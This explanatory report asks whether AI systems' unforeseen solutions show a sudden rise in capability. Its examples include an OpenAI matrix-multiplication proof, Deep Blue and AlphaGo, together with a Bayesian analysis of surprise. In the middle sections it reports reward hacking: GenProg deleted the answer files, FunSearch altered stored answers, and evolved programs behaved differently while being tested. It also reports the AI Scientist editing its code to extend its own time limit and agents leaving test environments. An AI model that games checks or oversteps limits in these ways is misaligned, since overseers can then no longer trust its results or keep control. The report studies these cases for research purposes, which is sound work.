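# Unforeseen AI solutions as evidence of a sudden rise in capability

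## What an unforeseen solution is, and what a transition would be

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes solve a problem in a way that the people running them did not expect, or produce a result that nobody asked for. People who report such cases often claim that AI has suddenly become more capable. Surprise alone does not establish that claim, though it may be right. The operator (the person or team that sets a system its task and runs it) may not have thought hard about what the system could do. An older system might have solved the same problem if anyone had tried it, and there may have been thousands of unreported failures for a single reported success. A recent case from theoretical computer science shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart.

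### The circuit bound in OpenAI's matrix manuscript

On 24 November 2026, the AI company OpenAI published *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, a manuscript by an unnamed internal model. It is 111 pages long (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). On 4 December, New Scientist reported that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had noticed something in it that OpenAI had not announced. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, the model had apparently proved, on the way to its main result, a kind of lower bound on Boolean circuits that specialists had sought for decades.

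The main result concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices, or square grids of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that better methods can get arbitrarily close to. It cannot be below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is at most about 2.81, later work lowered that bound to about 2.371, and in October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ω is at most 9/4. The November manuscript contains a matching lower bound, which would make ω exactly 9/4. The existence of any lower bound above 2 shocked the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson more than the value itself. He wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open question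 in his field.

Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* explains how the proof uses circuits to reach a contradiction. It starts with a network that sorts a list and compares neighbouring entries to find repeats. If ω were below 9/4, the fast multiplication method could be used to compress many such networks into one, repeatedly, until the result was smaller than any network that finds repeats can be. So ω is not below 9/4. The argument needs a proven minimum size for networks that find repeats, and that minimum drew the attention of Zamir and Williams.

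A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates, each of which takes one or two bits and outputs one. A circuit's size is its number of gates. If the answer to a problem depends on all n input bits, a circuit needs at least n − 1 two-input gates just to connect them. Claude Shannon used a counting argument in 1949 to show that almost all functions of n bits need far more, on the order of 2ⁿ/n gates. But for any concrete problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, researchers had only proved minimums proportional to n. The titles in the reference list of *A $(17/7-o(1))n$ Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) show the progress: two linear bounds by Claus Schnorr in 1974, then bounds of 2.5n, 3n, 3.1n and 4n for various functions.

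The problem in OpenAI's manuscript is element distinctness, which means deciding whether all the entries in a list are different. The Bulgarian news site Fakti gives the new minimum as n(log n)ᵃ gates, where a is some positive constant. Since (log n)ᵃ grows without limit, the bound eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of n, and this faster-than-linear growth is what matters to specialists. The numerical gain is modest. For a million bits, log n is about 20, and if a were 0.1 the extra factor would be about 1.35, less than the factor of 4 that researchers had already proved for another function. When the entries are about log n bits long, the bound can't rise above about n log n, because a circuit with about that many gates can sort the list and compare neighbours.

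Zamir thinks the circuit bound may be more important than the matrix result, and he connects it with P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly can also be solved quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* still listed the question as open on 3 December. To settle it through circuits, someone would have to show that the circuits for some quickly checkable problem outgrow every power of n. The bound of n(log n)ᵃ falls far short of that, and element distinctness can already be solved quickly anyway. Infobae reports Zamir's estimate that if the chance of a resolution was 1% yesterday, it may now be 5%.

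The October ceiling is the best supported of these results. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) reworks its proof with a different main tool, and the new version holds over every field, that is, every number system with the four usual operations. For the November floor, OpenAI released a formalisation in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Reports conflict on whether it covers methods that use division. Kasanmascheff writes that it does, while Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports, citing the documentation, that it does not. This discrepancy matters less because Strassen showed in 1973 that division cannot lower the exponent over an infinite field. Three proof checkers accepted the division-free version in an AI-assisted audit that Carlos Toledo organised. In September,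 however, the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun posted a preprint claiming that ω is 2, which cannot be right if the November floor is. The machine-checked proof is strong evidence against Sun's claim, provided that the Lean statement correctly expresses the theorem.

The circuit bound is less well verified. Fakti reports that OpenAI did not note it separately and that nobody has fully verified it in Lean. A separate preprint of 4 December, also not peer reviewed, contains a superlinear bound for element distinctness. Zamir told New Scientist that he was sure the circuit bound is correct, because the step from the Lean-checked part to Boolean circuits needs little further mathematics. His view is plausible, since a machine-checked proof by contradiction must either contain, in some form, the minimum that it contradicts or assume it. But he is only one expert, and he found the text long, confusing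 and badly written. OpenAI calls the whole collection "raw research data", as NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* notes, and warns that some of the results may have problems. As of early December 2026, the circuit bound was probably correct but had not been properly checked.

### New methods, loopholes and by-products

An unforeseen solution is a result or method that the operator did not expect from the system on a given task. This definition covers very different kinds of results and methods.

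Sometimes the system reaches the operator's intended goal by a new method. The lower bound on ω is an example. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said that the model had been working on the bound since the October release, so the company was looking for such a result, and the odd part is the detour through lists with repeated entries. Other examples are Move 37, the Go move with which DeepMind's AlphaGo startled commentators in 2016, and the disproof of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture that OpenAI announced in May 2026.

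Sometimes the system finds a loophole, meeting the goal as the operator stated it but not as the operator meant it. For example, a program told to bring the number of failing tests to zero could delete the tests. Some loopholes take ingenuity to find and others take none, so finding one is weak evidence of a system's capability and may be better evidence that the task was loosely worded.

Sometimes the system also produces a by-product, a result that nobody requested. Zamir counts the circuit bound as one, since OpenAI had not asked the model for it. The label doesn't fit perfectly, because the model needed a bound of this kind to reach its contradiction, which made the by-product part of the proof.

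It is also unclear whether the circuit bound was unforeseen in the strict sense. Infobae reports that the company failed to notice it, which goes further than the evidence. The manuscript's abstract mentions the limit on element distinctness, OpenAI did not answer New Scientist's questions, and Zamir said only that he did not know whether anyone there had reviewed the work before publication. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI recognized the result, or somebody did and thought the abstract was announcement enough. The recorded surprise came from outsiders, who were in no position to know what OpenAI's staff expected of the model.

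### Capability, elicitation and transitions

Suppose the circuit bound holds up, and suppose OpenAI's staff were as surprised as everyone else. What would follow about the progress of AI?

Capability here means what a system can do when given suitable prompts, tools and effort, whether or not anyone has asked. Elicitation is the work of bringing a capability out through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Much of it happens in the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and further tries. An operator sees only the combined result of capability and elicitation. If a system does something in November that no system did in June, the model may have improved, or someone may have asked a better question and let it run for longer. Bubeck's remark suggests that the model had up to seven weeks for the lower bound, which is a great deal of elicitation. An earlier model given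 the same time might or might not have found the proof.

A control run would help to settle that by testing whether an earlier system could also have solved the same problem. Without one, the date of a discovery shows only that the capability existed by then. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* notes that some older version of ChatGPT surely could not have been prompted to solve the unit-distance problem, but nobody knows which version that is. It would also help to know how many problems or attempts lie behind the reported successes, because one theorem from ten attempts is different evidence about a model than one from ten thousand.

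In this report, a transition is a rise in capability clearly larger or faster than expected from the earlier trend. Rapid progress that continues the trend does not count. If scores have doubled every year for five years, another doubling in the sixth year is not a transition.

A transition can be a level jump or a slope change. Suppose the best systems' scores on some measure have followed a straight line, y = a + bt, where t is time in years and b is the gain per year, and that individual systems typically land within a distance σ of the line. In a level jump, one system lands many times σ above the line. Dividing its excess by b gives the discontinuity size, which is the number of years of progress, at the earlier rate, that the advance delivered at once. In a slope change, the line gets steeper from some date, with b rising to b′, even if no single system stands out. If the yearly gain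 doubles, then a year later new systems are only b above the old line, which is 2σ if σ is about half a year's progress at the earlier rate. It therefore takes several systems to detect a slope change with any confidence, and one remarkable theorem could at most point to a level jump.

An example of a claimed level jump is o3, a model that OpenAI presented in December 2024. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, called its result on ARC-AGI-1, a test made of abstract visual puzzles, a "step-function increase in AI capabilities", in a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces. By Chollet's account, OpenAI's models had gone from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and o3 scored 75.7%. That is 70.7 points above the last model at an earlier rate of 1.25 points a year, which gives a discontinuity size of about 57 years. This estimate is not credible, because it extends a line through two points near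 the bottom of a scale that stops at 100%, and the same scores on a different scale would give a different answer. The result also depends on elicitation, since a version of o3 that used 172 times as much computing power reached 87.5%. Chollet may well have been right that something unusual had happened, but the earlier trend is too uncertain to measure the size of the jump.

A system can cross a practical threshold without going through a transition. Suppose its strength rises by 10 points a year, through 54, 64, 74 and 84, and a task takes a strength of 75. The system fails at the task for three years and succeeds in the fourth, although the last step was the same size as the others. A proof of an open problem in mathematics is either complete or it isn't, so the day it appears will look like a break even if the ability behind it grew steadily. Specialists had looked for a superlinear circuit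 bound since the 1970s, which is some evidence of how hard the problem was for humans, but not of how fast the model's ability grew. A real level jump may also pass unnoticed if the system gets slightly better at every task anyone cares about but still can't do any of them.

### From Lovelace to the Lovelace Test

People argued about what a machine's surprises prove long before there was any trend in capability to measure. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, an unforeseen solution must be something that people overlooked in their own instructions.

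Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950. "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency," he wrote, because he did not calculate carefully enough what to expect, or calculated in a hurry and took risks. He also argued that the objection wrongly assumes that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. A reader can know the premises of a proof without seeing what follows from them. OpenAI's manuscript, for example, was public for ten days before New Scientist reported its consequences for circuits.

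Turing's reply works against Lovelace, but if the machine surprises him because he did his sums carelessly, then his surprise measures how careful he was. If he had been more careful, the same machine would have surprised him less often.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci wanted a stricter standard than surprise, and in 2001 they proposed one in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. An artificial agent passes if it meets three conditions:

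1. It produces some output.
2. The output is no fluke of the hardware, and comes from processes that the agent can repeat.
3. The agent's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced the output.

This standard rules out surprises that come from carelessness, as Turing's did, because a hasty designer can go back and work out the explanation. BRUTUS, a story-writing program that Bringsjord and Ferrucci built, fails the standard because they knew how it put its stories together.

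The third condition does not separate weak large neural networks from strong ones. Engineers set up the training, and the training sets billions of numerical weights that no engineer chose. In 2019 nobody at OpenAI could have traced in detail how GPT-2, an early and weak language model, came to write a particular sentence, and nobody can do it for the November proof either. An observation supports a transition only if it is more likely when a transition occurred than when it did not, and the designers' inability to explain a solution is about equally likely either way.

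Understanding the proof is also different from understanding how the model produced it. Williams calls the method in the manuscript a completely new framework but cannot yet say precisely how it works. Mathematicians may well work that out with a few months of reading. How the network arrived at the proof is a question for people who study the insides of models. If they ever fully explained how it did so, the model would fail the Lovelace Test from then on, even though its capability would not have changed.

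## How AI systems reach solutions nobody foresaw

Nobody can yet trace how a large network arrived at a particular proof, but the procedure that produces unforeseen solutions is fairly simple. An operator chooses a score, such as the distance a simulated robot walks before it falls. A program generates many candidates, scores each one, keeps the best, and alters those to make new ones. It repeats this cycle, sometimes millions of times.

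An evolutionary algorithm starts with candidate designs or short programs and makes altered copies of the best ones. In reinforcement learning, the candidates are ways of behaving. An agent tries actions, and training makes the actions that led to a high score more likely next time. Both methods select candidates by score alone. Human designers reject most ideas before testing them, because the ideas look clumsy or break a rule of their field. The program may test those ideas too, unless the operator has thought to forbid them.

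*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) points out that many programs have outcomes nobody can predict from the code without running it. So carelessness like Turing's with his sums cannot account for every surprise.

### Search along paths that experts dismiss

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can change. Lehman and colleagues recount that after 5,000 generations the algorithm reached a perfect solution, as Thompson had hoped.

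Thompson was surprised by how the circuit worked. It functioned only at the temperatures of his laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of the one chip on which it had evolved. When he disabled the elements that had no connection to the main circuit, he expected no change, but the performance got worse. Those elements had apparently been influencing the others through some kind of electromagnetic coupling.

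An engineer would avoid such a design because it might fail on another chip or on a warm day. The score didn't measure performance on other chips or at higher temperatures, so the search didn't penalize the design. The algorithm contained no knowledge of electromagnetism, but it tested wirings on a real chip, and those that happened to benefit from the chip's physical side effects scored higher.

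Solutions that seem odd to people can be easy for a search to find. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for small robots with two wheels and two light sensors. The textbook way to make such a robot approach a light is to let each sensor drive the wheel on the opposite side. Some of the evolved robots backed into the light instead, and others spun their way towards it. Watson and Ficici analysed the possible settings and found that a very large share produce spinning, while only a tiny share produce the textbook solution, which needs a delicate balance. Spinning also kept working at high motor speeds, and the spinning robots got stuck in corners less often. The textbook solution is easy for people to understand, but that has little to do with how often a search will find it.

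A search can also succeed without any skill if it makes enough tries. If one random candidate in a million works, five million independent tries will find at least one that works with a probability of 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 99%. Selection usually does better than random tries because it builds on partial successes, and it can reach a solution even when some steps make the candidate worse. In an experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, about half of the populations of short self-copying programs evolved the ability to tell whether two numbers are equal. In two cases, the line of descent included a mutation that halved a program's fitness. A programmer improving the code by hand would probably have undone that change.

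### Gaps in the stated goal or the simulated world

A search can also end in a loophole, sometimes in the scoring itself. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, with the game's points as the reward. The agent circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

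In other cases the scoring is reasonable but the simulated world is flawed. OpenAI met this problem in 2019, when it trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, and gave the hiders a head start. Although the agents earned no reward for touching objects, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) reports that as many as six strategies appeared in turn, because each one gave the other team a new problem to solve. The timings below are totals from the start of training. The timing for locking the ramps is based on an interval given by the technology site Packt Hub.

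| Games played | Team | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Block the entrances with boxes to make a shelter |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Use ramps to get over the walls |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
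| Later still | Hiders | Lock the boxes as well |

OpenAI's researchers had hoped the agents would use objects inventively, but they had not planned for seekers to ride on top of boxes across the playground. Seekers could do this because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the game. In an early version with no outer boundary, hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely, until the team fenced the playground and penalised agents for leaving it. OpenAI admitted that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies.

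The agents certainly got better at hide-and-seek, but they could surf only because of a flaw in how the simulator handled movement. They first surfed some 270 million games after they began locking the ramps. A spectator would have seen no new strategy in that time and then a startling one, although the agents had been training by the same method throughout.

### Joining techniques from distant fields

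Some unforeseen solutions combine ideas that specialists had kept apart. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, which are particles of light whose properties are linked. He told Dharna and colleagues that the program stored a description of what each piece of equipment in his laboratory did to light. It assembled pieces at random, calculated the resulting quantum state, and reported any setup in which all the photons were maximally entangled. It also saved useful setups so that later designs could include them as single parts.

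Krenn was looking for entanglement with many dimensions. Photons in a pair with three-dimensional entanglement can, for example, both be red, both green or both blue. He let the program use two crystals, each able to emit such a pair, and calculated that the combined state could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. When he came back after a week, the program had found a state with 10.

Krenn's arithmetic was right, but it assumed each crystal would contribute one pair of photons. In the program's design, all four photons came from either the first crystal or the second, with the two possibilities in a quantum superposition. The program arranged the paths so that the photons seemed to have passed through both crystals. Their crystal of origin became another property that could be entangled, and this took the state past Krenn's limit.

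Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, discussed this for several days before they understood it. They realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment that Leonard Mandel's group carried out in the early 1990s. Krenn hadn't known of it, and he says nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. Once the physicists understood the idea, they could extend it by hand, and they published it in 2017 as "Entanglement by Path Identity".

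A second connection came from counting the ways to combine one, two, three and four photon-pair sources, which gave 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. Krenn's team looked up the sequence in an online encyclopedia and found it in graph theory, the mathematics of points joined by lines. The sequence gives the number of ways to divide all the lines joining 2n points into groups, so that each group pairs off every point exactly once. The physicists now write their experiments as coloured graphs, and several laboratories have since observed some of the effects predicted this way.

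Krenn's program had no information about Mandel and no concept of a research field. It tried arrangements of parts and kept a good one. People recognised the old experiment in the design and made the link to graph theory. Large language models differ because their training text covers many fields. When OpenAI's model used circuits that detect repeated entries to prove a result about matrix multiplication, it may have drawn on what it had learned about both. Such a connection could reflect broad knowledge, but Krenn's program shows that a search can produce something similar from a small set of parts and a week of computing.

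### What the collected anecdotes establish

Researchers used to pass such stories on by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues set out to record those from digital evolution, the field that runs evolutionary algorithms in computers. They sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and drew 32 anecdotes from the ones they selected. The researchers behind those submissions gave first-hand accounts and became co-authors, which made them answerable for what the paper said.

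Dharna and colleagues, who include two of the earlier paper's lead authors, extended the method to the rest of machine learning in August 2026. They advertised for anecdotes on social media and approached researchers who had told them a good story. They took 10 of their 26 anecdotes from published papers, posts and interviews, sometimes asking the researchers for clarification. They count the other 16 as newly documented, which is a little generous because contributors only added details to Move 37 and at least two other well-known cases. The paper lists the source of every anecdote, and in their call for anecdotes they promised contributors a chance to read the text before publication. The paper mostly leaves out tests that researchers staged to provoke deception or blackmail.

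These checks give good reason to believe the events happened, but they can't show how often such events happen, because both teams asked for surprising cases and then picked the best. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers in their field are surprised. They also warn about hindsight, because readers who already know the explanation tend to think they would have predicted it.

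Both papers conclude that unforeseen solutions are routine. The earlier one advises researchers to distrust their own scoring rules, to look for exploits as an adversary would, and to watch what their simulated creatures actually do. It adds that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will produce, though it still surprises them at times. The newer paper argues that the same optimisation yields both insights and loopholes across many kinds of algorithm. It favours AI that continues to surprise people, provided the surprises do good. The two collections are convincing evidence that the pattern exists, since similar stories come from dozens of unconnected projects over three decades.

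Many of the systems in those stories were extremely simple. In one case, they were programs that did little more than copy themselves. Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population of them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so whenever a program mutated, his software tested it in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates in the population eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs that marked the test. No program needed to understand anything to do this. The test deleted every program that copied faster while being tested, so the only faster copiers left were those whose mutations happened to stop them from copying during the test.

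Small systems have also found strategies that were new, or nearly new, to experts. In 2022 researchers trained modest reinforcement-learning agents on repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. The agents learned a form of extortion, a strategy that leaves the opponent little choice but to accept the smaller share. Game theorists had identified it only about a decade earlier. Dharna and colleagues observe that if the experiment had come first, the strategy might have entered the literature as a machine's discovery.

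So an unforeseen solution does not require a highly capable system. It requires only a score that a computer can calculate quickly, a large number of tries, and a space of possibilities that nobody has mapped. Engineers had all of these in the 1990s, and their systems surprised them then too, so we should probably expect more surprises even if capability has not jumped. A solution's difficulty can still be evidence of high capability, whether or not anyone foresaw the solution. Thompson's algorithm, for example, would never have produced OpenAI's matrix proof.

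### Loopholes that weaker systems miss

On the other hand, if only strong systems can find a particular loophole, then finding it is evidence of strength. The best example in *AI Finds A Way* comes from NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use to test agents. In one task, the agent must find the Oracle, a character who lives between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods often failed. In 2024, Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained agents by rewarding what a language model judged to be progress in the game, and 40% of attempts succeeded.

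The agents stayed on the first level instead of going down to find the Oracle. They looked for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating it makes the player's character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success.

Algorithms that researchers had previously tested in this environment had not found the trick. That is plausible, since an agent must complete several unusual steps before it receives any reward, and training can't reinforce steps that the agent almost never completes. Klissarov's team suspected that their language-model reward led to deeper exploration, but they were speculating. The methods also differ in more than strength. An older method with more training, or with a different bonus for exploring, might have come across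 the same mold.

Other cases show that finding a loophole can be an unreliable sign of capability. A team at the University of Freiburg applied a simple version of a decades-old evolutionary algorithm to the Atari game Q\*bert. The algorithm found a bug that made the platforms blink and the score climb rapidly, which raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers of a version of the game had not known of the bug, although people had been playing for decades.

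Strong and weak systems find similar kinds of loopholes. GenProg, an early program-repair system, produced a candidate repair that deleted the files holding the correct answers, after which every candidate got full marks. Years later FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems, produced code that altered the correct answer stored in the computer's memory. The FunSearch exploit probably took more knowledge of computers, but an observer who knew only that each system had tampered with the correct answers could not have told which was more capable.

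Greater competence can also make an agent less likely to exploit a loophole. OpenAI trained agents to play Minecraft, a building game, by having them imitate videos of human play and then using reinforcement learning. One agent, which had imitated a broad range of play, found a glitch that put an unusable item in its inventory. It collected the reward for crafting the item and never learned to make a pickaxe. A more specialised version, trained on the opening minutes of human games, did not learn to exploit the glitch. The researchers thought this was because it already knew how to craft basic tools. An agent that can craft real tools gets more reward from mining with them than from repeating the glitch, so it has less reason to use the glitch.

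Dharna and colleagues nevertheless conclude that foundation models, the large models trained on internet data, can "supercharge" the old failures. Their examples support a narrower claim, that these models can exploit things older systems had no access to. An agent in a boat race can only steer, but a model that writes code can change the program that runs it. The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry out machine-learning research, ran experiments that went past a two-hour limit. It edited its code to allow four hours, though its makers would have wanted it to speed up the experiment.

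Anecdotes are not enough to establish whether stronger models exploit flawed tasks more often. A stronger model should be able to find more of the flaws, but it may use fewer of them, because it can more often do the task as intended or because its developers have trained it not to cheat. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which agents had left the environments built to test them. Without control runs of weaker models in the same environments, it is impossible to tell from those incidents how exploitation changes with model strength.

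## What an observer's surprise can and cannot show

The standard measure of surprise in information theory is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that an observer gave an event beforehand. In base 2, where the unit is the bit, an event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of one quarter has 2 bits, and a one-in-ten-thousand event has about 13.3 bits.

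To work out whether an event is evidence of a transition, an observer needs two probabilities: how likely the event was if a transition had occurred, and how likely it was otherwise. Bayes' rule combines them with what the observer believed before:

odds after the event = odds before the event × P(event | transition) / P(event | no transition)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the odds of a transition start at 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. The event has a probability of 0.9 if there was a transition and 0.3 if there wasn't. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 19. The probability of a transition nearly triples to 3/22, or about 14%, but a transition is still improbable.

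This observer gave the event an overall probability of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.33, so its surprisal was only 1.6 bits. If the event were a thousand times rarer on both hypotheses, with probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0003, its surprisal would rise to about 11.6 bits and the observer would be astonished. But the likelihood ratio would still be 3, and the updated probability of a transition would still be 14%. However surprising an event is, it doesn't change the odds of a transition if it was equally surprising on both hypotheses.

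The result is much more sensitive to how often such events happen without a transition. The table keeps the starting odds at 1 to 19 and the probability of such an event under a transition at 0.9.

| Probability of the event without a transition | Probability of a transition after the event |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 7% |
| 0.3 | 14% |
| 0.03 | 61% |
| 0.003 | 94% |

Dharna and colleagues call the tendency towards unexpected behaviour "commonplace in modern AI". If they are right, the mere fact that a system has surprised its developers belongs near the top of the table. A more specific event, such as the proof of a particular theorem, may belong much lower. But placing it requires an estimate of how likely ordinary progress was to produce that proof, and a person who had never considered the question before hearing the news has no such estimate.

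Several surprises can be stronger evidence than one. Three events like the one in the example would multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 59% if they were independent under each hypothesis, but often they won't be. If observers have underrated current systems all along, that one mistake could produce all three surprises, and the second and third would add little evidence.

### Whose expectations

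An AI system's operator, a domain expert and a forecaster can give the same event very different probabilities because they know different things. The operator knows the system's hardware and its results in private tests, the domain expert knows how hard the task is for people, and the forecaster knows how fast earlier systems improved.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program built by Google DeepMind, played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Hajin Lee, secretary-general of the International Go Federation, had thought the two sides had equal chances, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. AlphaGo's victory therefore had a surprisal of 1 bit for her. It would have been 4.3 bits for someone who had given AlphaGo a 5% chance. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, seemed confident before the match and could see how the current version did against the one from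 the previous October, so the victory was presumably less surprising to him than to either of them.

A report that "experts were stunned" leaves out most of what a reader needs, including who the experts were and what they had expected. Two famous matches show how much these details can matter.

### Deep Blue's rook move

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov won the first of the six games. Near the end of that game, Deep Blue was losing but could have prolonged play with a rook check. Instead, it moved the rook to a different square and lost at once.

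The cause was a bug, which Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the machine's designers, described in his book *Behind Deep Blue*. *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, a forum thread that includes Hyatt, quotes the passage. The same bug had already made a smaller version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training match. A colleague of Hsu's fixed it that night.

The statistician Nate Silver gave the story its famous form in 2012, after interviewing another of the designers, Murray Campbell. In Silver's telling, which Boyd (2015) quotes, Kasparov concluded that the move must be "a sign of superior intelligence". The machine had supposedly searched 20 or more moves ahead, found that the check also lost, and rejected it. The inference is understandable, since Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, had at first suggested something similar, as another member of the forum reminded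 him. Hyatt had suggested that the move might have been the best one Deep Blue could find, which would have meant an extremely deep search.

It is unclear whether Kasparov drew that inference. Campbell offered it only as a theory, and told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that he didn't know whether it was true. Kasparov replied through his aide Mig Greengard that the idea was ridiculous and the move had no effect on him. According to the summary of his 2017 book in Collins (2017), *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov says he dismissed the move as the kind of inexplicable thing computers do in a lost position. Hassabis (2017), in *Demis Hassabis reviews “Deep Thinking”*, thinks the book "dispels the myth", and Hyatt calls the link between the bug and the defeat idle speculation.

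The story may also have merged two moves. Finley notes that people disagree about whether the decisive move came in the first game or the second, and quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising a refined move "of defending while ahead". Deep Blue was losing when it made the rook move, so Seirawan's description fits the second game much better. The bug is well documented, but its effect on Kasparov is doubtful. He denies the story about the first game, and embarrassment is unlikely to be the reason, because he freely admits that the second game overawed him.

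In the second game, Kasparov set a kind of trap that computers usually fell for. He expected Deep Blue to bring its queen forward and grab material, but it closed off his counterplay instead. In 1997 notes included in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014), the grandmaster John Nunn called the 36th move remarkable and wondered whether it came from very deep analysis or some subtle programming. Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened.

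The machine's log for the next move suggests a more mundane explanation. The queen move scored highest until Deep Blue searched one level deeper, when that move's score fell from 55 to 32. A bishop move then scored 37, and Deep Blue played it. When Hyatt gave Crafty the same position on old hardware, it switched to the bishop move within about half a minute. That doesn't settle Nunn's question about move 36, but it shows how an ordinary search on fast hardware could produce play that looked human.

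Deep Blue then made a real mistake that would have let Kasparov force a draw by checking the king indefinitely, but he resigned. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov would have tried for the draw against a human, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". Science Friday's *How Did A Computer Beat A Chess Grandmaster?* quotes Kasparov's later account that he had been so impressed by Deep Blue's play that he failed to see how badly he was playing. One surprisingly good move had led him to overestimate the machine's strength in the rest of the game, and he lost half a point by resigning. If the other results had stayed the same, a draw would have tied the match.

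None of this shows whether computer chess made a jump in 1997. Ratings are better evidence. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above the opponent is expected to average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, which is about 0.91 for a lead of 400 points and 0.99 for a lead of 800. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) describes a graph in which computer chess ratings rose in a remarkably straight line for several decades. Some readers objected, fairly, that equal steps in Elo may represent ever larger gains in quality, but that gives no reason to single out 1997.

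A steady rise would have carried computers past the world champion sooner or later, and Collins thinks that within a few years a much less highly tuned machine would have beaten Kasparov or his successor. Deep Blue could still have been somewhat above that steady trend. The size of the upset doesn't help much in judging whether it was. A University of Alberta report (1997) had predicted that Kasparov would win by 4 points to 2, and he scored a point and a half less than that.

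### What Move 37 was unlikely to be

On move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a diagonal approach to an opposing stone. Players learn to make such moves on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo made this one on the fifth. David Silver, who led the project, recalls that some Go players thought the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake. Lucas Baker, who was explaining the game to colleagues at DeepMind's London office, was also taken aback. According to Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, they spent the next hour or two unsure how the game would go.

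Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in October 2015, explains on Google Arts & Culture that the one-in-ten-thousand probability often quoted for Move 37 was AlphaGo's own estimate of the chance that a player would choose it. The estimate came from the policy network, a neural network that had learned from records of human games to predict the next move. AlphaGo used those predictions to decide which moves to examine first. It also estimated how likely each move was to lead to a win, and a high enough estimate could outweigh a low predicted probability. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that this happened with Move 37.

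The 13.3 bits of surprisal therefore measure how far the move was from human habits. They don't measure how unlikely AlphaGo was to play the move, which was probably not unlikely at all after the search. They are even less a measure of how unlikely it was that a program would play Go this well in 2016.

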